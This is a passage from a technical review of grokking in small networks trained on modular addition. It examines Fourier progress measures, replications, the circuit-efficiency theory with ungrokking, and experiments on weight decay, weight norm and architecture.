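*Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary $p$ groups reveals algorithmic structure*, by McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, has since extended the theory to groups whose elements are lists of numbers, added position by position modulo a prime. It reports a multidimensional version of the Chinese remainder theorem and neurons that activate only on coset structures. When the lists have two or more numbers, these groups have subgroups other than the trivial one and the whole group, even though the modulus is prime. The coset description can therefore give sharper predictions for them than for ordinary modular addition, where it applies to any wave.

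## Whether the progress measures hold in other runs

The dispute over clocks and pizzas is about trained networks, but Nanda and colleagues also argued that during training the Fourier mechanism grows steadily while test performance still looks stuck, and they devised progress measures to show it. They took the idea from Barak and colleagues (2022), who used the term for a quantity that changes before an abrupt jump, varies more smoothly than the jump and has a causal link to it.

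### Two losses and a measure of sparsity

Restricted loss and excluded loss both start from the logits of one saved checkpoint. For each candidate answer, the network outputs 12,769 logits, one per input pair (a, b), and a Fourier transform over a and b converts them into 12,769 components.

To get the restricted loss, Nanda and colleagues keep the constant and, for each key frequency, the four products of a wave in a and a wave in b. With five key frequencies that makes 20 products. They set all the other components to zero and compute the loss from what is left. This loss can fall long before the ordinary test loss, because it measures how well the waves would do if nothing else in the logits got in their way. (When they ablate the finished network in a similar way, they count 40 kept components and don't explain the difference.)

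Excluded loss, the reverse of restricted loss, is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key-frequency terms. A memorised table need not favour particular frequencies. If it is spread evenly over all the components, 20 of them hold only about 0.16% of it, so deleting them has almost no effect on the loss. A network that computes its answers by combining waves needs those terms to get the training pairs right, so excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the Fourier mechanism.

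The Gini coefficient, which Chan contributed, describes the weights and doesn't involve the loss at all. Nanda and colleagues take the Fourier transform of the embedding, or of the neuron-logit map, and record the total strength at each frequency. If the N strengths in increasing order are x₁ to x_N, and T is their sum, then

G = 1 − 2 Σᵢ (xᵢ/T) · (N − i + ½)/N.

If five of the 56 frequencies are equally strong and the rest are absent, G is 1 − 5/56, or about 0.91.

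Restricted loss would fall for a pizza network as well as for a clock. The pizza's factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| averages 2/π, or about 0.64, and the rest is waves in a − b. Multiplying those waves by cos(w(a + b − c)) gives terms such as cos(2wa − wc), which the restricted loss discards, leaving the clock formula at about 64% of its strength. A falling restricted loss is therefore evidence that waves in a + b are growing, but not that the network combines them as a clock does.

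### The original timeline

In the main network, the curves divide training into three phases, followed by a stable one.

| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Gini coefficients | Roughly flat | Rise slowly | Rise sharply |
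| Sum of squared weights | – | Falls | Falls sharply |

On this reading, the network builds a working mechanism over about 8,000 epochs, and the test loss drops only later, once the memorised answers start to disappear. Two other curves are consistent with this. The coefficients of the five cosines in the logits grow gradually, and restricting a half-trained network to its key frequencies makes it more accurate.

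The boundaries come from bends in the curves, so epoch 9,400 is approximate. The restricted loss is smoother than the test loss, but it still bends when the jump begins.

The stable phase may not last either. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer, with the same layer sizes and 114 input symbols, that learned modular addition and later lost the ability to generalise. The study detects this collapse from the weights alone, by fitting a power law to the spectrum of each weight matrix. The exponent was close to 2 around the peak in test accuracy and moved away from 2 afterwards. Nanda and Lieberum had also seen an unexplained change in their network after epoch 43,000, so "stable" fairly describes the 40,000 epochs they analysed but perhaps not longer runs.

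### Repeats by the original team and by others

The original team repeated parts of the analysis on other networks, though not the same parts each time.

| Network | Measures plotted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four more seeds | Restricted loss, Gini coefficients | Same shape, different timing |
| Two-layer transformer, one seed | Excluded loss | Rises fairly smoothly before the jump |
| No weight decay, one seed | Excluded loss | Never rises, and no jump follows |

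In each of the four extra seeds, the restricted loss fell before the test loss. (The caption has "training loss" instead of "test loss", which must be a mistake, since the training loss falls in the first 1,400 epochs.) The two-layer result is less clear because those networks also had slingshots, which are sudden spikes in the loss during training.

The run without weight decay is a useful control, because a measure that rose in every network could not track progress towards generalisation. The run is hard to interpret, though, because a network that never generalises has no obvious key frequencies to exclude.

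Few direct replications of the two loss curves exist outside the original team, and none has turned up in a peer-reviewed paper. Of the informal reruns, Balcells's apparently covers only the original run, and *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* adds one newly trained network. No other team seems to have published both curves for a set of new seeds or for another architecture. No one has reported failing to replicate the curves, but with so few attempts, this is only weak evidence that they hold in other runs.

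### Moving before the test loss

The evidence that restricted loss moves first is consistent across all five seeds, while the evidence for excluded loss comes only from the main network and one two-layer network. Both results concern the early growth of the mechanism, and they partly agree with the circle that appears early in 575-lab's checkpoints.

The Gini coefficient does much worse on this test. It rises slowly at first and increases most during clean-up, while the test loss falls, so it is better for showing what happens during the jump than for predicting it.

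The coefficient also fails in some networks that generalise well. The dropout networks of Nanda and colleagues reached about 99.6% test accuracy or better with low coefficients, and the coefficient should also stay low in networks like Gromov's, which use every frequency. Sparse frequencies are therefore not necessary for generalisation. They don't guarantee it either, since the model of Pearce and colleagues memorised with periodic embeddings.

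### Predicting when the jump will come

A measure can change early without being useful for prediction. The main network's excluded loss rose for thousands of epochs before the test loss changed, and no particular value marked when that change would happen. Nanda and colleagues concede that they lack "a general notion of criticality" that would predict the timing in advance.

All five of their networks, trained from different seeds, finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and clean-up came at different times, so the time taken to memorise doesn't predict the delay before generalisation. Accuracy curves don't predict it either. Xu (2026) points out in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalise or may never do so.

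Xu looks for signals in the path that the weights take through training. In earlier work on six operations modulo 97, a single direction accounted for 68 to 83% of the variation along that path. Xu also intervened in training to test for causation. Suppressing the part of the gradient that points away from the main path prevented grokking. Increasing the curvature of the loss around the path did not make grokking happen sooner, even though this curvature changes before grokking.

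*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reviews earlier work against a stricter standard for early warnings, which requires the lead time, the rate of false alarms, a check that the stated uncertainty is right and a comparison with simple baselines. By that standard, the 2023 measures are descriptions rather than forecasts. The review cites Notsawo and colleagues, who use oscillations early in a run's loss curve to predict whether it will grok, but not when. The paper also reports that its own spectral indicator, which needed no labels, failed a confirmation test. That failure is a good reason to be wary of any signal found by looking back over completed runs.

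*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) proposes the MP ratio, a measure that requires no assumptions about the architecture or the loss. The main test used a two-layer network and addition modulo 37, with only the 703 pairs in which a is at most b, so that no test pair (a, b) had its mirror image (b, a) in the training set. Over 210,000 steps, the MP ratio signaled the transition, but the total size of the weights, which takes one line of code to compute, signaled it slightly earlier.

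### Working without the final frequencies

To compute the two losses at epoch 3,000, one has to finish training, find the key frequencies and then go back to the old checkpoint. Choosing the frequencies after training could make their growth look more orderly than it was. A restricted loss based on the final frequencies leaves out any frequency that grows for a while and then fades, as frequency 6 did in one of 575-lab's networks.

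Nanda and colleagues suggest in a footnote computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and taking the highest value, which requires no knowledge of the finished network. They say that the resulting curves are broadly similar but omit the plots. This is plausible because their published curves for the five key frequencies, removed one at a time, also change gradually.

The signal is probably weaker, however. In Balcells's ablations, the trained network still performed well after any one key frequency was removed. Removing one frequency should matter even less in a network that spreads the computation over all 56.

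One could also try to predict the key frequencies from the initial weights. In the theory of He and colleagues, each neuron settles on the frequency that starts with the best combination of strength and phase alignment, and that frequency's lead over the others grows exponentially. If this also held in the original transformer, one could choose the frequencies before training. But the proof covers networks without a train-test split, and it doesn't show which few frequencies a transformer with a shared embedding will keep.

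He and colleagues also divide grokking into stages. Their network first memorises the training pairs through a "perturbed" version of the competition between frequencies, then generalises in two stages, in which weight decay removes noise and refines the waves. This resembles the 2023 timeline, except that in their account the competition has already begun during memorisation, while Nanda and colleagues describe the key frequencies as unused until epoch 1,400. The two accounts may be compatible, because waves can grow in the weights before the network's answers depend on them.

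Not all researchers divide grokking into three stages. He and colleagues cite research that describes two phases, in which the network first barely changes its features and then learns new ones. They also cite Tian (2025), whose theory has three stages defined by how independently the features develop. It seems safer to treat the 2023 phases as a useful description of some curves than as natural divisions that every analysis should find.

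### Other operations and other learners

The most extensive outside use of Fourier progress measures is in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, by Furuta and colleagues. They trained one-layer transformers on many operations modulo 97, averaged results over three seeds, and tracked two new measures that don't require a list of key frequencies.

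Fourier frequency density (FFD) measures sparsity. At p = 97 there are 48 frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine. FFD is the share of these 96 waves that are more than half as strong as the strongest wave of the same kind (cosine or sine). If four frequencies dominate, FFD is about 0.08. The Fourier coefficient ratio (FCR) is the strength of the weaker wave at each frequency divided by that of the stronger, averaged over all frequencies. A low FCR means that one of the two waves tends to dominate at each frequency.

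| Operation | FFD of the embedding | FCR of the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| a + b, a − b | Falls | Stays high |
| a × b | Stays at 1.0 | Falls |
| ab + b | Falls | Falls |
| aⁿ + bⁿ, odd n | Falls more than for even n | Falls less |
| aⁿ + bⁿ, even n | Falls less | Falls more than for odd n |
| a² + ab + b² | No change, and no late generalisation | – |

Part of this pattern arises because a number and its negative have the same nth power when n is even. A network can therefore treat the two alike, and cosines are the waves that have the same value at both.

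The new measures give little early warning of grokking. Furuta and colleagues report that the bend in FFD or FCR almost coincides with the point at which test accuracy levels off, so these measures change along with the jump in accuracy, much as the Gini coefficient does. Which of the two changes also depends on the operation, so somebody training a network on an unfamiliar task would not know which to watch, or whether a flat curve meant that nothing was happening.

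A flat curve can be misleading. For multiplication, FFD stays at its maximum even though the network generalises, because it is calculated with the numbers in their usual order rather than Nguyen's order of logarithms.

Another experiment by Furuta and colleagues fits this explanation. They froze a transformer that had grokked addition, except for its embedding and unembedding, which they trained on multiplication. The transformer learned the task, and with little training data it did so faster than a network trained from scratch. A new embedding could relabel each number by its logarithm and leave the rest of the computation unchanged. The method is inconsistent, though, since a transformer frozen after learning subtraction couldn't relearn even subtraction.

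Furuta and colleagues also computed a restricted loss for elementary arithmetic and concluded that the networks depend in subtle ways on frequencies other than the significant ones. This is the closest another team has come to a negative result on restricted loss. It suggests that the discarded components are not always noise, but it does not contradict the original finding, because the analysis appears in their discussion of subtraction and seems to concern finished networks.

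Grokking also occurs without a neural network. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar and colleagues used kernel machines, which make predictions from weighted similarities to the training examples. Between rounds of fitting, the method adjusts these similarities using the average gradient outer product, a matrix that shows which combinations of inputs most affect the predictions. He and colleagues note that this involves no backpropagation. The model has no embedding or neuron-logit map, so the Gini coefficients of those matrices can't be tracked. Restricted loss could in principle still be measured, because it can be calculated from the scores for each candidate answer alone.

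### Phase alignment or larger weights

The strongest objection to progress measures is that many quantities drift during training, and any that do will correlate with test accuracy. Chryseis Liu (2026) tested a candidate measure against this objection in the blog post *Seeking an “Effective Loss” for Grokking in Modular Addition*. The test used 251 checkpoints of a ReLU network with 512 neurons and p = 23, trained with a weight decay of 2. Test accuracy first reached 95% at epoch 10,400.

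Liu's score measures how closely neurons follow the phase rule, under which a neuron's output phase should be double its input phase. For each neuron and frequency, it multiplies the cosine of the discrepancy, which is 1 for perfect alignment, by the squared strengths of the input and output waves. The raw score is the sum of these terms. The normalised score divides that sum by the total of the multipliers, which removes the effect of the waves' overall strength.

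| Quantity | Correlation with test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Size of all the weights | 0.94 |
| Raw alignment score | 0.85 |
| Strength of the waves, ignoring phase | 0.85 |
| Normalised alignment score | 0.42 |
| Alignment from one combined phase per frequency | −0.21 |

The measure in the last row is unreliable because it adds together the waves of neurons with the same frequency. These neurons have phases spread around the whole circle, so their waves nearly cancel, and the phase of the tiny remainder is almost arbitrary. At one checkpoint, the score indicated strong alignment although the individual neurons had little. The choice of coordinates mattered just as much, since two ways of pairing the Fourier coefficients gave raw scores with a correlation of −0.99.

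Liu finds the raw score the most interesting because it peaked at epoch 9,400, about 1,000 epochs before the threshold. But the raw score is the normalised score times the total strength of the waves, and the normalised score was already close to its maximum well before then. The peak must therefore come mainly from the strength of the waves rather than their alignment.

After training accuracy levelled off at epoch 2,200, the normalised score looked better, with a correlation of 0.94, and it passed a test in which Liu shuffled blocks of checkpoints. But the post gives no figure for the size of the weights over the same period, so it is unclear whether alignment was the better predictor. Over the full run, adding the normalised score to a regression on measures of size raised the explained variance only from 93.5% to 94.2%, and its coefficient was slightly negative. The normalised score had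 correlations of 0.76 to 0.995 in six other runs, but the post does not report the same comparison with size for them.

Liu concludes that the score is a useful observable but not yet an explanation, which seems right. Weight size is not a universal measure of progress either. In Liu's run, larger weights were associated with higher test accuracy overall, whereas in the original transformer the weights shrank during circuit formation and clean-up.

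Nobody seems to have tested restricted and excluded loss in a comparison like this. There is more reason to think they track the mechanism, since they measure what the network's answers depend on. But restricted loss can also fall just because the cosines get larger, and a regression on weight size would show how much restricted loss adds beyond weight size.

### Whether the output layer organises first

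Measures taken from different layers need not move together. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, argue that the output weights arrange themselves into a circle first and the embeddings follow. Their argument starts from the training signal. If h is the vector that enters the last layer, W holds the output weights, q the predicted probabilities and y the correct answer as a one-hot vector, the gradient of the loss with respect to h is proportional to

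W(q − y).

The gradient passed back towards the embeddings always starts as a combination of the columns of W, so once those columns lie in a plane, the gradient starts in that plane too. Weight decay then shrinks whatever part of the embeddings receives no gradient.

They also explain why the weights should arrange the 97 answers on a circle in a plane when the answers could spread over 96 dimensions. In their example, spreading out lowers the loss by only about 0.24 but raises a complexity measure, which corresponds to weight decay, from about 13.9 to 96.5. The circle has the lower total loss once the penalty per unit of complexity exceeds roughly 0.003.

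The proposed order is plausible, but the paper derives it from theory and earlier studies and includes no training curve that measures it. The theory also fits these networks only loosely. It assumes a single circle, while the original transformer's output weights needed ten dimensions for five frequencies. It also treats the vector h as a sum of contributions from a and b, which leaves out the ReLU layer's effect.

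That omission matters because, with only a sum, the network would read the answer from the midpoint of two points on a circle. For about half of all pairs, the midpoint lies on the side opposite the right answer, so the solution Tan and colleagues derive would get those pairs wrong. ReLU neurons fix this by responding the same way to opposite midpoints. They also pass different signals back for different inputs, so the embeddings need not stay in one plane as neatly as the theory suggests.

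The Gini coefficients could provide a direct test of whether the output layer leads, because Nanda and colleagues tracked them for both the embedding and the neuron-logit map in five seeds. If it does, the neuron-logit curve should rise first. Nanda and colleagues describe both curves as rising sharply during clean-up and mention no lag. In all 27 further networks for which they list final values, the neuron-logit map ended up sparser than the embedding, but that doesn't establish which became sparse first. 575-lab's released checkpoints would allow the same comparison of curves.

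## Whether weight decay and clean-up explain the jump

Nanda and colleagues measured the growth of the Fourier mechanism and proposed a cause for the sudden improvement that follows. A network can fit its training pairs either by memorising them or by building the mechanism. On their account, weight decay favours the mechanism because it fits the pairs with smaller weights, and this bias also drives the clean-up that makes the test loss drop.

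Nanda and colleagues speculate that grokking depends on how heavily weight decay penalises each solution. The penalty for memorising grows with every pair added to the training set, while the penalty for the mechanism stays the same, so the mechanism has the lower penalty once there are enough pairs. Grokking should occur when the mechanism's penalty is only slightly lower. The mechanism also has to be harder to find, or the network would learn it from the start. They call the evidence for this account "only suggestive".

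### Varying the weight decay and the data

In the original setup, a network trained without weight decay never generalised. Nanda and colleagues then tried other forms of regularisation, with three seeds each. Dropout at 0.2 or 0.5 led to grokking in every seed. An ℓ1 penalty, which is based on the absolute size of each weight rather than its square, never did. They suggest that ℓ1 pushes a network to use few neurons, whereas the Fourier mechanism needs many. But the smallest coefficient they tried was 1, and the network has about 226,000 weights, so the penalty may have been far larger than the prediction loss.

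The paper contradicts itself on the effect of stronger weight decay. The text and a figure caption both state that more weight decay makes grokking faster, but the same passage reports that grokking takes about 3,000 epochs with a weight decay of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 with 1, and 20,000 with 3.

The epoch counts for weight decay settings of 0.3 and 3 are probably swapped. Weight decay shrinks weights at a rate proportional to its setting, so the setting times the number of epochs should stay roughly constant. The products range from 900 to 60,000 as printed, but they all fall between 5,000 and 10,000 if the two counts are exchanged. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) also found faster grokking with stronger weight decay, in a network without attention.

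The amount of training data had a large effect as well.

| p | Share of pairs | Training pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 10%, 20% | 1,277; 2,554 | No generalisation in 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 30–50% | 3,831–6,385 | Delayed generalisation |
| 113 | 60% or more | 7,661 or more | Immediate generalisation |
| 401 | 5%, 10% | 8,040; 16,080 | Memorisation only |
| 401 | 20%, 30% | 32,160; 48,240 | Immediate generalisation |

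The p = 113 results fit the cost argument well. The networks that generalised immediately mostly learned the same Fourier mechanism as the others, so the mechanism doesn't depend on the delay. Nanda and colleagues found a similar effect of data on three other tasks. For example, a network learning to add five-digit numbers showed no gap between training and test loss when it kept receiving new examples, but it grokked when trained on only 700 examples.

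At p = 401, none of six weight decay settings between 0.3 and 8 produced a delay with 30% of the pairs. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to the larger training set. However, the networks trained on 10% of the pairs at this prime only memorised, even though they had over four times as many examples as the main p = 113 network and saw each number in slightly more of them. The mechanism presumably also incurs a larger weight penalty at p = 401, because the network needs embeddings for 401 numbers. So the number of pairs alone does not determine the outcome. The usual delay might still appear between 10% and 20%, a range Nanda and colleagues did not test.

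### Circuit efficiency and its predictions

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the weight-decay argument into a theory with testable predictions. They were not on the original team, although each team thanked members of the other in its paper.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" defines a circuit as a mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into logits, and calls it efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Even when every training answer is right, larger logits lower the loss by making the network more confident, but weight decay penalises the weights needed to produce them. Training can therefore reduce the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one. Grokking follows if the generalising circuit is more efficient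 than the memorising one but slower to learn.

Varma and colleagues first checked this logic in a simulation with two lookup tables, one general and one memorised, whose strengths training could adjust. With both conditions in place, the test loss fell late. When they made the general table less efficient, the loss never fell, and when both tables learned equally fast, it fell without delay. The simulation shows that the two conditions are sufficient to produce a late drop, but not whether real networks meet them.

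To measure efficiency in transformers with p = 113, they needed networks that used only one of the circuits. They trained the memorising networks on random labels, which leave nothing general to learn. They trained the generalising networks on large training sets and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits lay in the "trigonometric subspace", the part that the trigonometric algorithm can produce. If that subspace consists of waves in a + b − c, a pure pizza network would fail the check, because those waves account for at most about 81% of the variance in its logits.

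As the training set grew, memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same logits, while generalising networks did not. The theory predicts this, although efficiency varied considerably between seeds. The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical training-set size, which Varma and colleagues used to predict two new effects.

If a network that has already generalised continues training on fewer pairs than the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising, and the network should lose its ability to generalise, which is called ungrokking. Test accuracy did fall sharply, from nearly perfect to nearly zero, as the training set shrank past a certain size. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. This was also predicted, because the strength should affect how fast the network changes but not which circuit is more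 efficient.

**Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture of both circuits and end with middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly did this, including one with 83% accuracy. The theory allows this outcome but doesn't require it, since training could also select only one circuit.

Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for the theory. If the general circuit were just slow to learn, we would not expect a network that had learned it to lose it. Ordinary forgetting usually comes from training on new examples, and here the researchers only removed old ones.

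If the theory is right, some of the 2023 failures may have been runs that stopped too early. The semi-grokking runs used 12 to 16% of the pairs, and some stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. The original network trained on 20% may therefore have needed far more than 40,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues suggested that p = 53 required a weight decay of 5 because a small table needs stronger decay to favour the general solution. According to Varma and colleagues, the strength of the decay shouldn't change which solution is favoured, so the runs with a weight decay of 1 may also have been too short.

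### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues' best-known division run grokked without weight decay, which a theory based on weight decay does not explain by itself. Varma and colleagues call this their theory's biggest limitation. They suggest that gradient descent is already mildly biased toward efficient circuits and that weight decay adds to this bias. Nanda and colleagues suggest that slingshots, which are sudden spikes in loss, have a similar effect in runs without weight decay. Many of their one-layer networks grokked without slingshots, so the spikes are not necessary for grokking when weight decay is present.

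In a cleaner counterexample, Gromov's networks grokked under plain gradient descent with no regularisation, and their weights began to grow when test accuracy started to rise. This refutes the general claim that grokking needs regularisation or shrinking weights. The explanation could still hold for the original transformer, because Gromov used a squared-error loss, which sets a fixed target for each output, so ever larger logits do not keep lowering the loss. Regularisation still made his networks grok in fewer epochs and with less data.

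The kind of regularisation can vary too. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports grokking with an ℓ1 penalty on tasks with sparse solutions, and with a penalty that favours low-rank matrices on tasks with low-rank solutions. The ℓ2 norm of the weights cannot explain the jump in these cases. This limits the scope of the 2023 explanation, but the results are still consistent with the broader idea that a penalty can favour the general solution.

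Kumar and colleagues (2023) describe grokking as a change from lazy learning, in which a network fits the data while barely changing its features, to feature learning. This could be another description of the Fourier mechanism forming. It would contradict the explanation based on weight decay and clean-up only if the change in the original transformer happened for reasons unrelated to weight decay.

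Prieto and colleagues (2025) instead point to a numerical problem they call softmax collapse. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises their argument that a network can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its logits, until the probability calculation breaks down and generalisation stalls. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 plus any positive number below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to exactly 1. With 113 candidate answers, the computed loss for a pair is therefore exactly zero once the right answer's logit exceeds all the others by about 21.

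The 2023 network may also have failed without weight decay because its logits grew beyond a workable range, whether or not weight decay also favoured the circuit that needs smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues knew about the rounding problem, since they could induce slingshots by lowering the precision of the loss. Their normal runs therefore used higher precision, which makes rounding a less likely cause of the failure but does not rule it out. The numerical argument challenges only this piece of evidence and does not explain ungrokking.

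### Holding the weights at a fixed size

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks with different architectures and activation functions, all of width 512, had weights of similar size when they grokked. This does not show that weights have to shrink to a particular size before a network can generalise, because a correlation between weight size and generalisation does not establish which causes the other.

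Truong and colleagues tested the idea by controlling the size of the weights directly. They first trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 59. When test accuracy reached 90%, its weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) was about 54.6. They then repeated training with the same initial weights and data, but starting at a point after memorisation, they rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value.

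| Norm relative to the free run | Norm held at | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so the weights do not have to cross a threshold. But larger weights greatly delayed grokking. Over most of this range, the number of steps grew roughly as e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the relative norm, so each increase of 0.1 in ρ about doubled the delay. A transformer without LayerNorm (a common operation that standardises the size of activations) was even more sensitive to the norm, and it is the closer match to the original network, which also had no LayerNorm. The effect was much weaker with LayerNorm, which largely separates the size of the weights from the network's output.

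How long the norm is held matters too. Changing the norm once and then letting training continue freely shifted the grokking time by only about 15%. Truong and colleagues found that networks held at low norms grokked no faster than stronger weight decay would explain, but at high norms they measured delays that no weight decay setting could reproduce. This is good evidence that weight size itself affects the timing.

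This experiment contradicts the idea that the total size of a network's weights has to fall for it to generalise. It is compatible with the efficiency theory, because circuits can still compete when the norm is fixed. If the loss enlarges one circuit's weights, the rescaling shrinks all the others. Truong and colleagues did not manipulate the Fourier waves, so they cannot say whether the mechanism formed later in the high-norm networks or just took longer to displace the memorised answers.

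In their experiment, none of the networks at a relative norm of 1.30 grokked within 20,000 steps, and the researchers had concluded in an earlier report that large weights prevented grokking. With 30,000 steps, however, most of these networks generalised. The 2023 run without weight decay may also have been too short, so its failure to generalise doesn't prove that it never would.

A more direct test of clean-up would be to switch off weight decay in the original setup at about epoch 9,400, just before the test loss drops. If the loss still fell at the usual time, something other than weight decay would have to be removing the memorised answers.

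### Changing the network or the penalty

Yildirim tried to remove the delay by restricting the architecture. The experiment used a one-layer transformer with p = 113 and 30% of the pairs, close to the original setup. Yildirim rescaled the vector that carries information through the network to length 1 before and after each layer's contribution, so the network could store information only in the vector's direction. Yildirim also limited the logits to between −10 and 10. Each row of the table is an average over ten seeds.

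| Learning rate | Network | Weight decay | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | LayerNorm | 1 | 54,160 |
| 0.0001 | Fixed length | 1 | 2,400 |
| 0.0001 | Fixed length | 0 | 2,480 |
| 0.0006 | LayerNorm | 1 | 7,800 |
| 0.0006 | Fixed length | 1 | 1,560 |
| 0.0006 | Fixed length | 0 | 820 |

Training and test accuracy rose together in the fixed-length networks, even without weight decay. A network can therefore find the general solution without weight decay if its architecture restricts it in another way. Limiting the logits alone did not remove the delay, which suggests that softmax collapse was not the only cause.

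It is hard to tell which effect of the restriction mattered, because rescaling the vectors makes memorisation harder, as intended, but also changes how strongly each training step affects the network. On S5, the group of rearrangements of five objects, 16 of 20 ordinary networks generalised, while all 20 fixed-length networks fitted the training data perfectly but failed to generalise. Yildirim concludes that the restriction helps only when it suits the structure of the task.

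In a separate experiment, Yildirim replaced learned attention with equal weights in the LayerNorm networks. All ten generalised without the usual delay, and Yildirim argues that learned attention helps networks memorise. Learned attention can't be the general cause of grokking, since the networks of Gromov and of Truong and colleagues have no attention and still show a delay. Yildirim also changed a setting of the optimiser, AdamW, so the change in attention may not be the only reason the delay disappeared.

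Yildirim is also wrong to say that the pizza algorithm relies on memorisation, since the pizza networks of Zhong and colleagues answered every unseen pair correctly. Yildirim's successful networks clearly used Fourier waves, because keeping only their five strongest frequencies preserved over 99% accuracy. But the reported fits to waves in a + b explained at most about 63% of the variance, which is weak evidence for the clock algorithm.

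Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani, in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, changed the penalty rather than the architecture, applying an ℓ1 penalty to the Fourier components of the embedding and unembedding to encourage the network to use few frequencies. They report that this bypasses grokking and trains models up to three times faster.

Nanda and colleagues had found no grokking with an ℓ1 penalty on the raw weights. The new result supports their suggestion that a penalty's effect depends on which quantities it makes sparse, although the penalties may also have differed in strength. It is direct evidence that encouraging sparse frequencies can speed up learning, which the rising Gini coefficients could not establish. But the new penalty builds in knowledge of the solution, so its success does not show that ordinary weight decay works the same way.
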